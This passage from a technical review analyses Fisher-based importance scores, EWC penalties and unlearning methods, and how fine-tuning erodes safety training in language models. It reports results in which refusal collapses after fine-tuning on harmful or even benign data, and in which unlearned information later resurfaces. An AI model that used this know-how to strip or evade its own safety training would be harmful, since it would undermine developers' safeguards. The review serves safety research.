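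These results assume that the behaviour stays linear in the weights, that every example shares the same pattern of sensitivities, and that the task rewards the same behaviour that the scores describe. They also assume that training runs long enough. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.01 has to move 100 times as far as one with a sensitivity of 1 to contribute the same amount to the behaviour, which may be too far for the linear approximation to hold. Under gradient descent, it also approaches its equal share 10,000 times more slowly. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would speed this up because it adapts the step size to each weight. Its first steps are about the same size for every weight, so even without a penalty the first weight's share would start nearer 60%.

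### Does the missing part of the matrix matter?

In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) proved that, for a model that is linear in its weights and trained with squared loss, the full penalty gives exactly the model that joint training on the old and new data would give. The diagonal penalty has no such guarantee. Heckel showed that on some classification problems, a model trained with it has an error rate at least one and a half times the best possible, for every choice of λ and even with unlimited data.

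However, Heckel also proved that a diagonal penalty can be optimal even when it approximates the full matrix badly, if the two tasks have a suitable geometry. This may explain why EWC nearly matched joint training when each new task was to recognise the same handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled, but failed when a small model learned the digits two at a time. A poor approximation is therefore a reason to expect the penalty to fail, but whether it does depends on the tasks.

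In real networks the diagonal approximation can be very poor. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The relative error of the diagonal version was close to 1.0 at every noise level they tried, so almost all of the matrix lay off the diagonal. (In the three-weight illustration, the same error is 0.56.) They also built a penalty around the single dominant direction. In a sequence of 20 image-generation tasks, it reduced forgetting from 25.8 points to 15.2 on a standard measure of image quality when training also included samples from the earlier model. The more accurate approximation did not help without those samples, since forgetting was 41.3 points with the new penalty and 34.2 with the diagonal one.

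Two experiments with cruder constraints on language models fit the idea that training uses spare routes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) froze the layers up to the depth at which refusal appeared to depend on them, then fine-tuned six safety-trained models on a hundred harmful examples. Refusal still fell almost to zero in all six, though freezing helped in four of them when there were fewer harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 17 shifted where refusal could be recovered from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. *Safety Anchor* (2026) limited how far the weights as a whole could move. Between steps 60 and 600, their distance from the starting weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while a harmfulness score rose from 8 to 73. Neither experiment weighted its constraint by importance, so they support the existence of spare routes but provide little evidence about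 equal shares.

### Curvature and the loss of safety

The illustration assumes that the data rewards the unwanted behaviour. But models also become less safe when they are fine-tuned on data unrelated to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens in ordinary fine-tuning, without a penalty.

Safety is measured here by the log-probability the model gives to a set of good answers. After a small movement Δ of the weights, the loss of safety is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix for those answers. The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue measures how sensitive the answers are to movement along it. If d directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in a model with n weights, a random movement has on average only d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 10 directions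 and a billion weights, that is one part in 100 million. If fine-tuning on arithmetic moves the weights in a random direction, it should therefore be harmless.

Springer and colleagues argue that the picture fails when three things hold together, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Low-rank sensitivity means that a few directions do carry nearly all the sensitivity. Initial orthogonality means that the fine-tuning gradient at first has almost no component in those directions, so training looks safe. Curvature coupling means that the gradient turns towards them as the weights move. Early in training, the movement after time t is

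θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + O(t³)

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian. The term −tg nearly misses the sensitive directions. The term with Hg reflects the change in the gradient along the way, and if it has a component in those directions, the weights drift into them in proportion to t². Since the loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the drift by 4 and the loss by 16, which would look like a sudden failure after a quiet start.

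The theory assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning that its answers match the ideal distribution exactly, so the loss of safety has no first-order term. An appendix weakens this assumption to a lower bound on the loss near the starting point. But that bound can hold only if the gradient of the safety measure is zero at the start, so the model must still begin at a stationary point for safety, and real models are probably near one at best.

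The fourth-power law also holds only for a limited range of t. Under the condition, the initial gradient can have a small overlap ε with the sensitive directions. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, the proven lower bound on the drift is γt²/2 − εt, minus terms of order t³, where γ is the strength of the coupling. The bound is positive only once t exceeds 2ε/γ, and by then the expansion may no longer be accurate. The proof of the t⁴ law also leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law can be recovered if the initial direction has no first-order effect on the probabilities of the safe answers. Those probabilities then change by order t², and the KL divergence, which depends on the square of the change, is of order t⁴. But part of that t² change comes from the curvature of the model's own outputs, which γ doesn't measure and which could cancel the coupling,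 so the paper's description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" is too strong.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, most of them with 100 examples. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it scored between 1.38 and 1.77 for the three benign datasets, 3.65 for bad medical advice, 3.82 for risky financial advice and 4.51 for openly harmful examples. Qwen was more fragile, and training on 100 ordinary arithmetic problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42. The paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either arithmetic or dialogue summaries.

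The test for low-rank sensitivity used Fisher matrices computed from 100 safe answers, after each module's gradients were compressed to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, but 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the steepness within the first 100 is evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight change in each finished model. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. It missed a set of 100 instruction-following examples that earlier researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety. Training on these raised Llama's harm score to 3.70, but their overlap was similar to that of benign data. With LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions that the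 original Fisher matrix doesn't contain. The score can't be used to predict harm before training because it requires the weight change. The experiments support the idea that a few sensitive directions matter, but they didn't measure the coupling γ or check that harm grows as t⁴, so the mechanism that is supposed to push weights into those directions remains untested.

### What carries over to penalties on harmful parameters

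The expansion in t holds for any set of directions, including those that a harmful behaviour depends on. Curvature could therefore move the weights along these directions even if the gradient is orthogonal to them at the start. The t⁴ law doesn't apply to harmful answers, because a safe model is not at an optimum for them. Their log-probability can change in proportion to the drift, which grows as t².

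Adding a full Fisher penalty of strength λ changes the second-order term of the expansion to (t²/2)(H + λF)g. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, Fg is about zero, so the penalty does nothing to the initial drift. It resists only after some drift has built up, and the resistance then grows with the distance. A one-off filter, which removes the sensitive component from only the first gradient, never resists the drift. The theory is therefore a stronger objection to such filters than to EWC.

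Penalties have their own weakness, because the Fisher matrix changes during training. Springer and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. Their result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. A penalty computed once, at a clean model, would keep penalising movement along the original directions after the behaviour had come to depend on others. In EWC, this would add to the spreading.

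The theory allows the sensitive directions to affect other behaviour as well as safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues from fine-tuning experiments that they do. If the same is true of the directions for harmful behaviour, a stronger penalty on them would also restrict ordinary learning.

### Fisher geometry and refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the Fisher information for refusals through safety training and then benign fine-tuning. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalue in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Both figures come from 100 examples, so sample size alone can't explain the difference. The comparison is better evidence for low-rank sensitivity than a steep eigenvalue curve for safety alone.

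Further safety training cut the top eigenvalues for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign instructions then raised the top eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions, while the middle layers continued to flatten. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

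The eigenvalues come from the empirical Fisher with refusals as labels, so they also depend on how confidently the model refuses. But a change in confidence should affect all layers in roughly the same way, so it can't easily explain why the eigenvalues rose in the last layer and fell in the middle ones.

Their causal test gives little evidence about where the damage occurred. They copied the safe model's activations after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the answer begins, and this restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But those activations already contain the results of every earlier layer, and only a final normalisation and a readout matrix follow, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

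After safety training on 10,000 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to the test prompts. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 59.6%. With LoRA, which limits the update, the rate rose more slowly, to 11.0% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000. Choosing the benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still left more than half of the answers unsafe. This fits Springer and colleagues' claim that a gradient can look safe at first and still lead to harm, although a low-conflict gradient may still overlap with the sensitive directions.

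The same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63% to 47%, although Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. Refusal was much easier to restore. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and starting the answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The model had evidently kept its capacity to refuse. If harmful behaviour is equally persistent, a penalty could suppress it while leaving most of what produces it in place, and further training could then bring it back.

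### Does concentrated learning conflict with spreading?

Other theory seems to predict the opposite. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that the expected gradient of weight i can't exceed √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training method, where Fᵢ is the weight's true Fisher information. For the same training method, a weight with a hundredth of another's Fisher information therefore has an upper limit on its expected gradient that is a tenth as large.

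They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with the 1% expected by chance. They also chose a set of weights before training, froze the rest and compared accuracy afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.7%, and training every weight raised this to 56.4%.

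| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

These results don't contradict the illustration. Zhang and colleagues trained without a penalty, and in that case the illustration also predicts concentrated learning, with the most important of its three weights supplying 82% of the change. The illustration's gradients are exactly proportional to √Fᵢ. Learning starts to spread to the other weights when a penalty discourages changes to the most important ones.

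The two results would conflict only if training the remaining weights couldn't improve the model, and the random sets suggest that it can give much of the improvement. Training a random 5% of the weights gave about 74% of the full improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that the set of weights that supports learning need not be unique. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports a stronger result. Across three models and two kinds of task, training a random 1% of the weights matched or beat training all of them, and sets with almost no overlap all succeeded. Zhang and colleagues got only a quarter of the improvement from a random 1%, but they used the same learning rate for every set, and the random sets may have needed a higher one. In either case, training a high-Fisher set is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

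The bound also gives less protection when someone fine-tunes a safe model on harmful answers, which is the case that matters most for safety. For reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the factor multiplying √Fᵢ is at most 0.5. For supervised fine-tuning, the factor grows with the mismatch between the data and the model's own answers. If the data always contains an answer that the model would give once in 1,000 times, the factor is about 32. A safe model is very unlikely to give harmful answers, so training on them could still produce large gradients for weights with low Fisher information.

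A random 5% of the weights includes about a twentieth of the highest-scoring ones, so even these experiments don't show what the low-scoring weights can do alone. A direct test would freeze the top 5% and train the other 95%, then replace the freeze with an EWC penalty and measure how each group's share of the change shifts over time. Zhang and colleagues compared their high-Fisher sets only with random sets and full training.

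## Tests of whether the scores find the right parameters

The calculations in the last section assumed that importance scores correctly identify the weights a behaviour depends on. In some experiments, researchers test this indirectly by using different scores in EWC and measuring how much the network forgets. In others, they plant information in weights they chose beforehand, so they can check the scores against a known answer.

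### Comparing Fisher estimates

Van de Ven compared five ways of computing the Fisher information for EWC. In the experiments, a network learned the ten classes of an image dataset two at a time, while EWC protected what it had already learned. Split MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Split CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Each accuracy below is the average over 30 runs at the end of training, using the best λ for that method.

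| Fisher estimate | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | CIFAR training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Empirical, batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

The choice of estimate made almost no difference on the digits. On the photographs, the exact calculation beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points. Van de Ven calls this substantial, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the runs were independent, the gap is only 1.6 times its standard error. The empirical Fisher also achieved 89% of the exact calculation's improvement over training without EWC.

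The best λ varied much more, and was orders of magnitude larger for the batched estimate than for the exact one. Averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them explains part of this difference. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual examples average to about zero. If they are also independent, the square of their average over a batch of 128 is about 1/128 of their average square. The batched scores are then too small by a common factor, which a larger λ can offset.

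That justification doesn't hold when a safe model is scored on harmful answers. The model's loss on those answers is not at a minimum, so the average gradient is far from zero and dominates the batched score. Opposite gradients from different answers then cancel, as they do in signed scores, and increasing λ can't correct for this.

Kunstner and colleagues had warned against the empirical Fisher based on theory and experiments in optimisation, where researchers use it to rescale every training step. In van de Ven's comparison, replacing the data's labels with sampled ones gained only half a point, which is too little to show whether the warning also applies to EWC. EWC may be less sensitive to errors in the scores because it uses them only to set the strength of a penalty. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly and saving time by using fewer examples. Exact computation is practical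 with two classes, but for a language model, sampling the outputs is more practical.

### When the model is too confident

Liu and Chang found much larger differences on a harder problem. Their networks had to tell all the classes apart at the end, whereas Van de Ven's had a separate output layer for each task and only had to choose between two classes. In one experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the network learned 50 classes first and the other 50 in five steps. Its final accuracy was 14.6% with EWC, 19.3% with synaptic intelligence, 35.4% with memory aware synapses and 50.2% with their correction to EWC, which reverses the logits while computing the scores.

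The largest gain came on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the correction raised final accuracy from 11.4% to 66.2%. It helped less when the network learned CIFAR-100 in 20 equal steps, reaching 18.0% compared with 5.5% for ordinary EWC. The correction also reduced forgetting in a model that learned four tasks combining images and text. With ordinary EWC, the model ended up losing 91% of its gain on one of the earlier tasks, compared with 27% with the correction. Accuracy on the newest task was nearly the same with both methods.

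Liu and Chang blame the near-zero gradients of confident networks, which leave EWC's scores too small to protect the weights. They checked this by computing scores for the final layer from the training images of a single class and adding them up by output class:

| Score | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.219 | 0.136 | 0.018 |
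| Memory aware synapses | 14.44 | 8.53 | 25.48 | 10.26 | 18.08 |
| Corrected EWC | 5.30 | 6.55 | 41.38 | 2.51 | 11.12 |

The EWC scores are tiny, as the explanation predicts, but ordinary EWC already gave the correct class 56% of the importance shown in the table. The correction raised that share to 62%, but its main effect was on scale, increasing the score for the correct class about 190-fold. Memory aware synapses gave the correct class only 33%, which fits the claim that this score protects weights the task doesn't need.

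A larger λ could compensate for a change that scales every score by the same factor. Liu and Chang report results for the corrected method with λ between 1,000 and 50,000, but they don't report a similar search for ordinary EWC. Their code also squares the gradient of a whole batch, and in van de Ven's experiments the best λ for this shortcut was far from the best λ for the other methods. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better-matched λ. The rest would have to come from changes that λ can't reproduce, such as how much each example and each layer counts.

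### What synaptic intelligence picks up

Synaptic intelligence is meant to measure how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) analyses a bias in this score and relates it to the Fisher information. A short calculation for plain gradient descent shows how such a bias can arise.

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so a weight's gradient g is the average gradient m over the whole dataset plus noise with variance v. The step moves the weight by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. If the score multiplies this movement by the gradient of the same batch, it credits the weight with reducing the loss by ηg², which is η(m² + v) on average. The expected first-order reduction in the loss on the whole dataset is only ηm².

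Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight moves back and forth without improving anything, but after 100 steps synaptic intelligence credits it with lowering the loss by 10. Late in training, m is close to zero for most weights, and v is then proportional to the average squared gradient of individual examples, which is the empirical Fisher. Synaptic intelligence can therefore measure much the same thing as EWC. If both scores select the same weights for a harmful behaviour, this is weaker evidence that those are the right weights than agreement between two independent measures would be.

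None of these comparisons shows that a score identified the right weights. A network can still perform well on its old tasks because EWC protected the weights that store what it learned from them, or because EWC protected enough weights overall. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers need to know which weights store what the network learned from those tasks.

### Planting the answer

If researchers use one attribution method to locate a fact and then test another method against that location, they learn only whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model saw the data.

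The researchers used 1,200 synthetic personal profiles containing details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They split the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks from this selection. Then they continued training two existing models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the profiles. Ordinary text could change every weight. For text about a profile, the training code computed the whole gradient and set it to zero outside that group's 5%.

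The models performed about as well on general benchmarks as before, and they memorised enough of the profiles to test unlearning. They didn't memorise enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect traces of the masks in the weights. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.485, barely better than the 0.438 expected from guessing.

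The target data came from three groups and the preservation data from the other three, so the information to be forgotten had entered the model through 15% of the eligible weights. After running an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how it had changed. They tried several scores, including the size of the change and whether it reversed the change made during planting. They reported each method's best AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

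These are the results for email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model. The last column is the percentage of tokens in answers about forgotten people that still matched the truth.

| Method | AUC | Tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which edits a few chosen layers | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO, which can change any weight | 0.515 | 17.7% |
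| OracleGrad, which gets the true location | 0.915 | 1.6% |

The pattern held for both models and all four kinds of data. SimNPO's AUC stayed between 0.512 and 0.516, and the oracle's between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle's high AUC is expected, because Boglioni and colleagues allowed it to change only the planted weights. It is below 1.0 probably because some of those weights didn't change. If the score were the size of the change, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that 83% of the planted weights changed and the rest tied with the other weights at zero.

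The oracle also did little collateral damage. In the larger model, SimNPO lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, while the oracle's score changed by at most 1.5 points. But a method could remove the answers without locating the parameters precisely. In the same model, MemFlex located them no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500, yet it forgot about as much as the oracle and still got every token right on the preservation data. It was much less confident in the preserved answers, though, giving them an average probability of 25% or less, compared with more than 99% for the oracle.

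### The resurfacing test

Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether the forgotten details could come back. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of people, whose details it had memorised but never been made to forget. Afterwards they counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of the profiles, SimNPO for fewer and the oracle for the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases information, while imprecise unlearning only hides it. The results for other kinds of data support this less clearly. SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

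The oracle also uses a different unlearning objective from SimNPO and can change only 15% of the eligible weights. Either difference could account for some of its advantage. Running the oracle's objective on a random 15% of the weights would have isolated the effect of location, but Boglioni and colleagues didn't do this.

### Why gradients may miss planted weights

LACUNA's AUC evaluates the weights that unlearning methods change, not raw Fisher scores, so it doesn't test those scores directly. There is still good reason to expect Fisher scores to do badly on it.

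Take one matrix W in the network, which turns an input x into an output Wx. For a single token, the gradient of the entry in row i and column j is

gᵢⱼ = eᵢxⱼ

where eᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to output i, and xⱼ is input j. The formula doesn't contain the entry's own value or any record of whether training was allowed to change it. LACUNA scattered the planted weights at random, so planted and unplanted entries share the same rows and columns. Their gradients should therefore have nearly the same distribution, and so should their Fisher scores, which are averages of squared gradients.

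The weight-times-gradient score does include the entry's value, but this probably helps very little, because the classifier could hardly find the masks in the weights.

This would make Fisher scores bad at finding where the information entered the network, but they could still correctly identify which weights the output depends on now. An unplanted weight in the same matrix may affect the answer as strongly as a planted one, in which case changing it could suppress the answer just as well.

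### Unlearning in the wrong place

In 2023, Hase and colleagues raised a similar question about editing facts. According to *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), they examined causal tracing, which finds important parts of a model by intervening on its activations. Boglioni and colleagues say the work found no causal connection between successful editing and targeting the places that localisation methods pick out. But the experiments covered only one localisation method and single edits, so the method might have picked the wrong places.

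Lee and colleagues studied unlearning by fine-tuning. Their models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and had to forget a tenth of them. They worked with value vectors, which are rows of the second weight matrix in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each transformer block contains an MLP, and researchers often associate this part of the block with stored facts.

In the first experiment, three localisation methods each selected the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant, and unlearning could change only those. One of the methods, WAGLE, uses a score similar to those in this report. It starts from the signed weight-times-gradient score on the target data and adjusts it for the likely effect on the preservation data.

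Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention as the area under a curve, with higher values better. In Llama-3.1-8B, random selection scored 0.529 and WAGLE 0.525, while the other two localisation methods scored lower. In OLMo2-7B, random selection scored 0.582 and the best localisation method 0.542. Lee and colleagues also compared how well the models had forgotten when their general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level, and random selection again did best.

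WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so averaging its scores over whole vectors could have disadvantaged it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, which updates the top 80% of weights. This scored 0.532, while updating a random 80% scored 0.536. However, two sets that each contain 80% of the weights must overlap heavily, so a large difference was unlikely.

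The second experiment used no localisation method. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the preservation data alone. They then chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the target data by changing only those. They then ran unlearning on either the same vectors or a different random 10%. They repeated this with four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures of success, and none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With the negative preference optimisation (NPO) objective, for example, Llama's trade-off score was 0.619 for the vectors that had been trained on the target data and 0.625 for the different set.

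The average differences in the trade-off score were between 0.004 and 0.018, so any effect of location is probably small, though five runs per setting can't prove there is none. A further test with synthetic personal records gave 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the random one.

A model can lose a fact through changes to weights that don't store it, because an MLP layer's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Suppose training planted a fact by adding d to one value vector, which has a coefficient of 1 when the question concerns that fact. A second value vector has a coefficient of 0.5 on the same question. Subtracting 2d from the second vector changes the output by −d, which completely cancels what training added.

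This cancellation can produce wrong outputs on other inputs, which may use the second vector without the first. But with thousands of vectors, training can search for a combination that cancels on the target data and has little effect elsewhere. Lee and colleagues saw something like this when they trained the wrong vectors to reproduce each layer's MLP outputs from the model that had never learned the target data. The wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as the true ones.

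This is the rerouting problem in reverse: unlearning can suppress a behaviour through weights that don't store it.

### Storage and the best place to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) distinguished more sharply between finding information and knowing where to act on it. They inserted synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either its own weights or a low-rank adapter. A localisation score then identified which of the two had been used for each fact, with an AUROC (the same measure as LACUNA's AUC) of 0.981. For each of 36 facts, they also tried unlearning through the weights and through the adapter, with about six million editable parameters in each. Unlearning worked better in the place where the fact was stored for only 17 facts.

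The adapter was the better route for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the use of matched pairs suggests, storage would agree with the better route about half the time, however good the localisation was. The experiment shows that one kind of parameter can be easier to use for unlearning wherever the fact is stored. It provides much less evidence about choosing between similar weights in the same network.

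Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by what the planned update would do. Their Intervention Score starts with u, the direction in which the unlearning objective would move the weights. For each group, it estimates the effect of making only that group's part of the update, using the gradients of four test losses. The effect on loss q is

e_q = −⟨g_q, u⟩

where g_q is the gradient of that loss and the product covers only the weights in the group. The losses measure forgetting (F), damage to the preservation data (R), damage to other protected behaviour (P) and change in neutral behaviour (N). With the signs arranged so that a positive e_F means useful forgetting, the score is

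(e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε)

Suppose one group has a forgetting effect of 1.0, damages of 0.7 and 0.1, and a neutral effect of 0.2, giving it a score of about 1.5. A second group has a forgetting effect of 0.6, damages of 0.1 and 0.2, and a neutral effect of 0.1. It scores about 4, so it ranks higher despite its smaller forgetting effect. Like weight times gradient, this method gives a signed, first-order estimate, but it predicts the effect of the step training would take rather than the effect of deletion. A small denominator can still inflate the score of a group that has little effect on anything.

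The best set of weights depended on the objective. When Qian and colleagues selected sets of the same size for NPO and SimNPO, two closely related objectives, only about a quarter of the weight groups appeared in both.

They also compared their method with ten other ways of selecting weights, including a Fisher-based one and random choice. Every method selected columns of the MLP output matrices. The table gives each method's result minus the result for random selection, so a positive number means a better balance of forgetting and damage than random selection. The two datasets use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between them.

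| Selector | Fictitious authors, NPO | Fictitious authors, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Fisher | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| WAGLE | −0.13 | −0.29 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MemFlex | −0.09 | −0.20 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Storage score | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.73 | +0.45 |

On the fictitious authors, the Fisher-based selector did about as well as random choice and the other three did worse, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' results. On LACUNA, all four beat random choice. With the same model and data, the Fisher-based selector ranked second of the ten under SimNPO but eighth under NPO, so its usefulness varied with the objective.

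The gains on LACUNA can't come from finding the planted weights. LACUNA planted none in the last two blocks and scattered them evenly elsewhere, so every column outside those two blocks contains about the same share. The selectors must have found columns that are useful for another reason, perhaps because they affect the target answers strongly and the rest less. That supports Qian and colleagues' main argument better than the 17 out of 36 does.

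Their own method had a higher average than the selected rivals in all six LACUNA comparisons under NPO and SimNPO. Five of the fixed selectors beat it under gradient difference, a simpler objective that raises the target loss and lowers the preservation loss. Most of that deficit came from data on birth cities. Redoing the selection after 160 of 200 training steps brought a median gain of only 0.0025, when the average result was about 100. A selection based on the starting model therefore seems to have remained reasonably good in these short runs.

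### Can the results be reconciled?

LACUNA's oracle did very well using the true location, but Lee and colleagues found no benefit from using it. The experiments had different controls and measured different outcomes, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Lee and colleagues changed only the location of the editable vectors, keeping their number and the objective the same. Their experiment is therefore the better test of whether location improves the immediate trade-off between forgetting and retention, because LACUNA's oracle differed from the methods it was compared with in more than location. But Boglioni and colleagues, unlike Lee and colleagues, also tested whether the information came back.

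Where an edit is made could affect whether forgetting lasts, even if it doesn't affect whether the model forgets at first. In the example with two value vectors, subtracting 2d from the second vector hides the fact but leaves the planted d in the first. Later training that disturbs the second vector could then bring the fact back. Removing d from the first vector avoids this because the planted change is gone.

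Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) used interpretability to choose which components to train, and report that this choice made a stark difference to the results of unlearning and editing.

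The explanation still lacks a decisive test. In LACUNA, the oracle resisted resurfacing better than SimNPO for email addresses, but not for phone numbers or driver's licences. A decisive test would apply the same objective to the true weights in one model and to an equally large random set of weights in another, make sure both models initially forget the same amount, and then try to bring the information back.

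Planted information may also be stored differently from information learned in ordinary training. LACUNA forces facts into scattered weights, and Lee and colleagues force them into a random set of vectors, whereas ordinary training can use whichever weights fit the facts most easily. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, studied hazardous knowledge that models already had. They swapped activations between matched harmful and harmless questions to see which modules affected the answers. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect, so the knowledge was concentrated but still widely spread.

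Das and Roy used the size of the weight-times-gradient score to choose which weights unlearning could change within the selected modules. Changing 1% of the weights cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general ability. Changing 5% cut accuracy only a little further, to 38.8%, and kept 91.8% of general ability. A small set of weights was enough for most of the forgetting, but showing that the scores identified the right weights would require a comparison with a random 1% of the weights in the same modules.

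There is even less evidence that the scores can find the parameters behind harmful behaviour. All these experiments concern facts, which have clear right answers and which researchers can plant one at a time. A tendency to give dangerous advice has no single answer to remove, and nobody has planted such a tendency in known weights and then tested whether Fisher scores can find it.

### Choosing the location in advance

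LACUNA's training method suggests that developers don't have to search for information afterwards if they can control which weights learn from which examples. Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues developed it in 2025 as selective gradient masking, to remove capabilities from language models. Boglioni and colleagues adapted it for their masks, and they suggest confining any sensitive training data to particular weights or modules.

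A version for removal would reserve some weights for labelled target data, and examples with that label could change only those weights during training. The developer would later delete the reserved weights or reset them to their starting values. This version uses no importance score, because the labels and the mask determine which weights the target data can change.

Deleting the reserved weights works only if the rest of the model can function without them. In LACUNA it might not, because training on ordinary text could change the planted weights along with all the others. A model designed for deletion would have to keep its ordinary abilities from depending on the reserved weights. The reserved set also needs enough capacity. Boglioni and colleagues found that models memorised less when each group of profiles could change only 5% of the weights than when it could change all of them.

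Harmful examples that the developer fails to label can change any weight, so some of the harmful behaviour may end up outside the reserved set. The method also has to be used while the model is learning the behaviour, so it can't be applied to a finished model that already misbehaves.

Fine-tuning is a more promising setting, because the developer still has the clean weights and can decide where the new learning goes. But in emergent misalignment, the same examples teach both the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour. Routing works on whole examples, so it can't separate the two. If every example trains the reserved weights, resetting those weights removes the task along with the misbehaviour.

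## Deleting parameters and comparing weight changes

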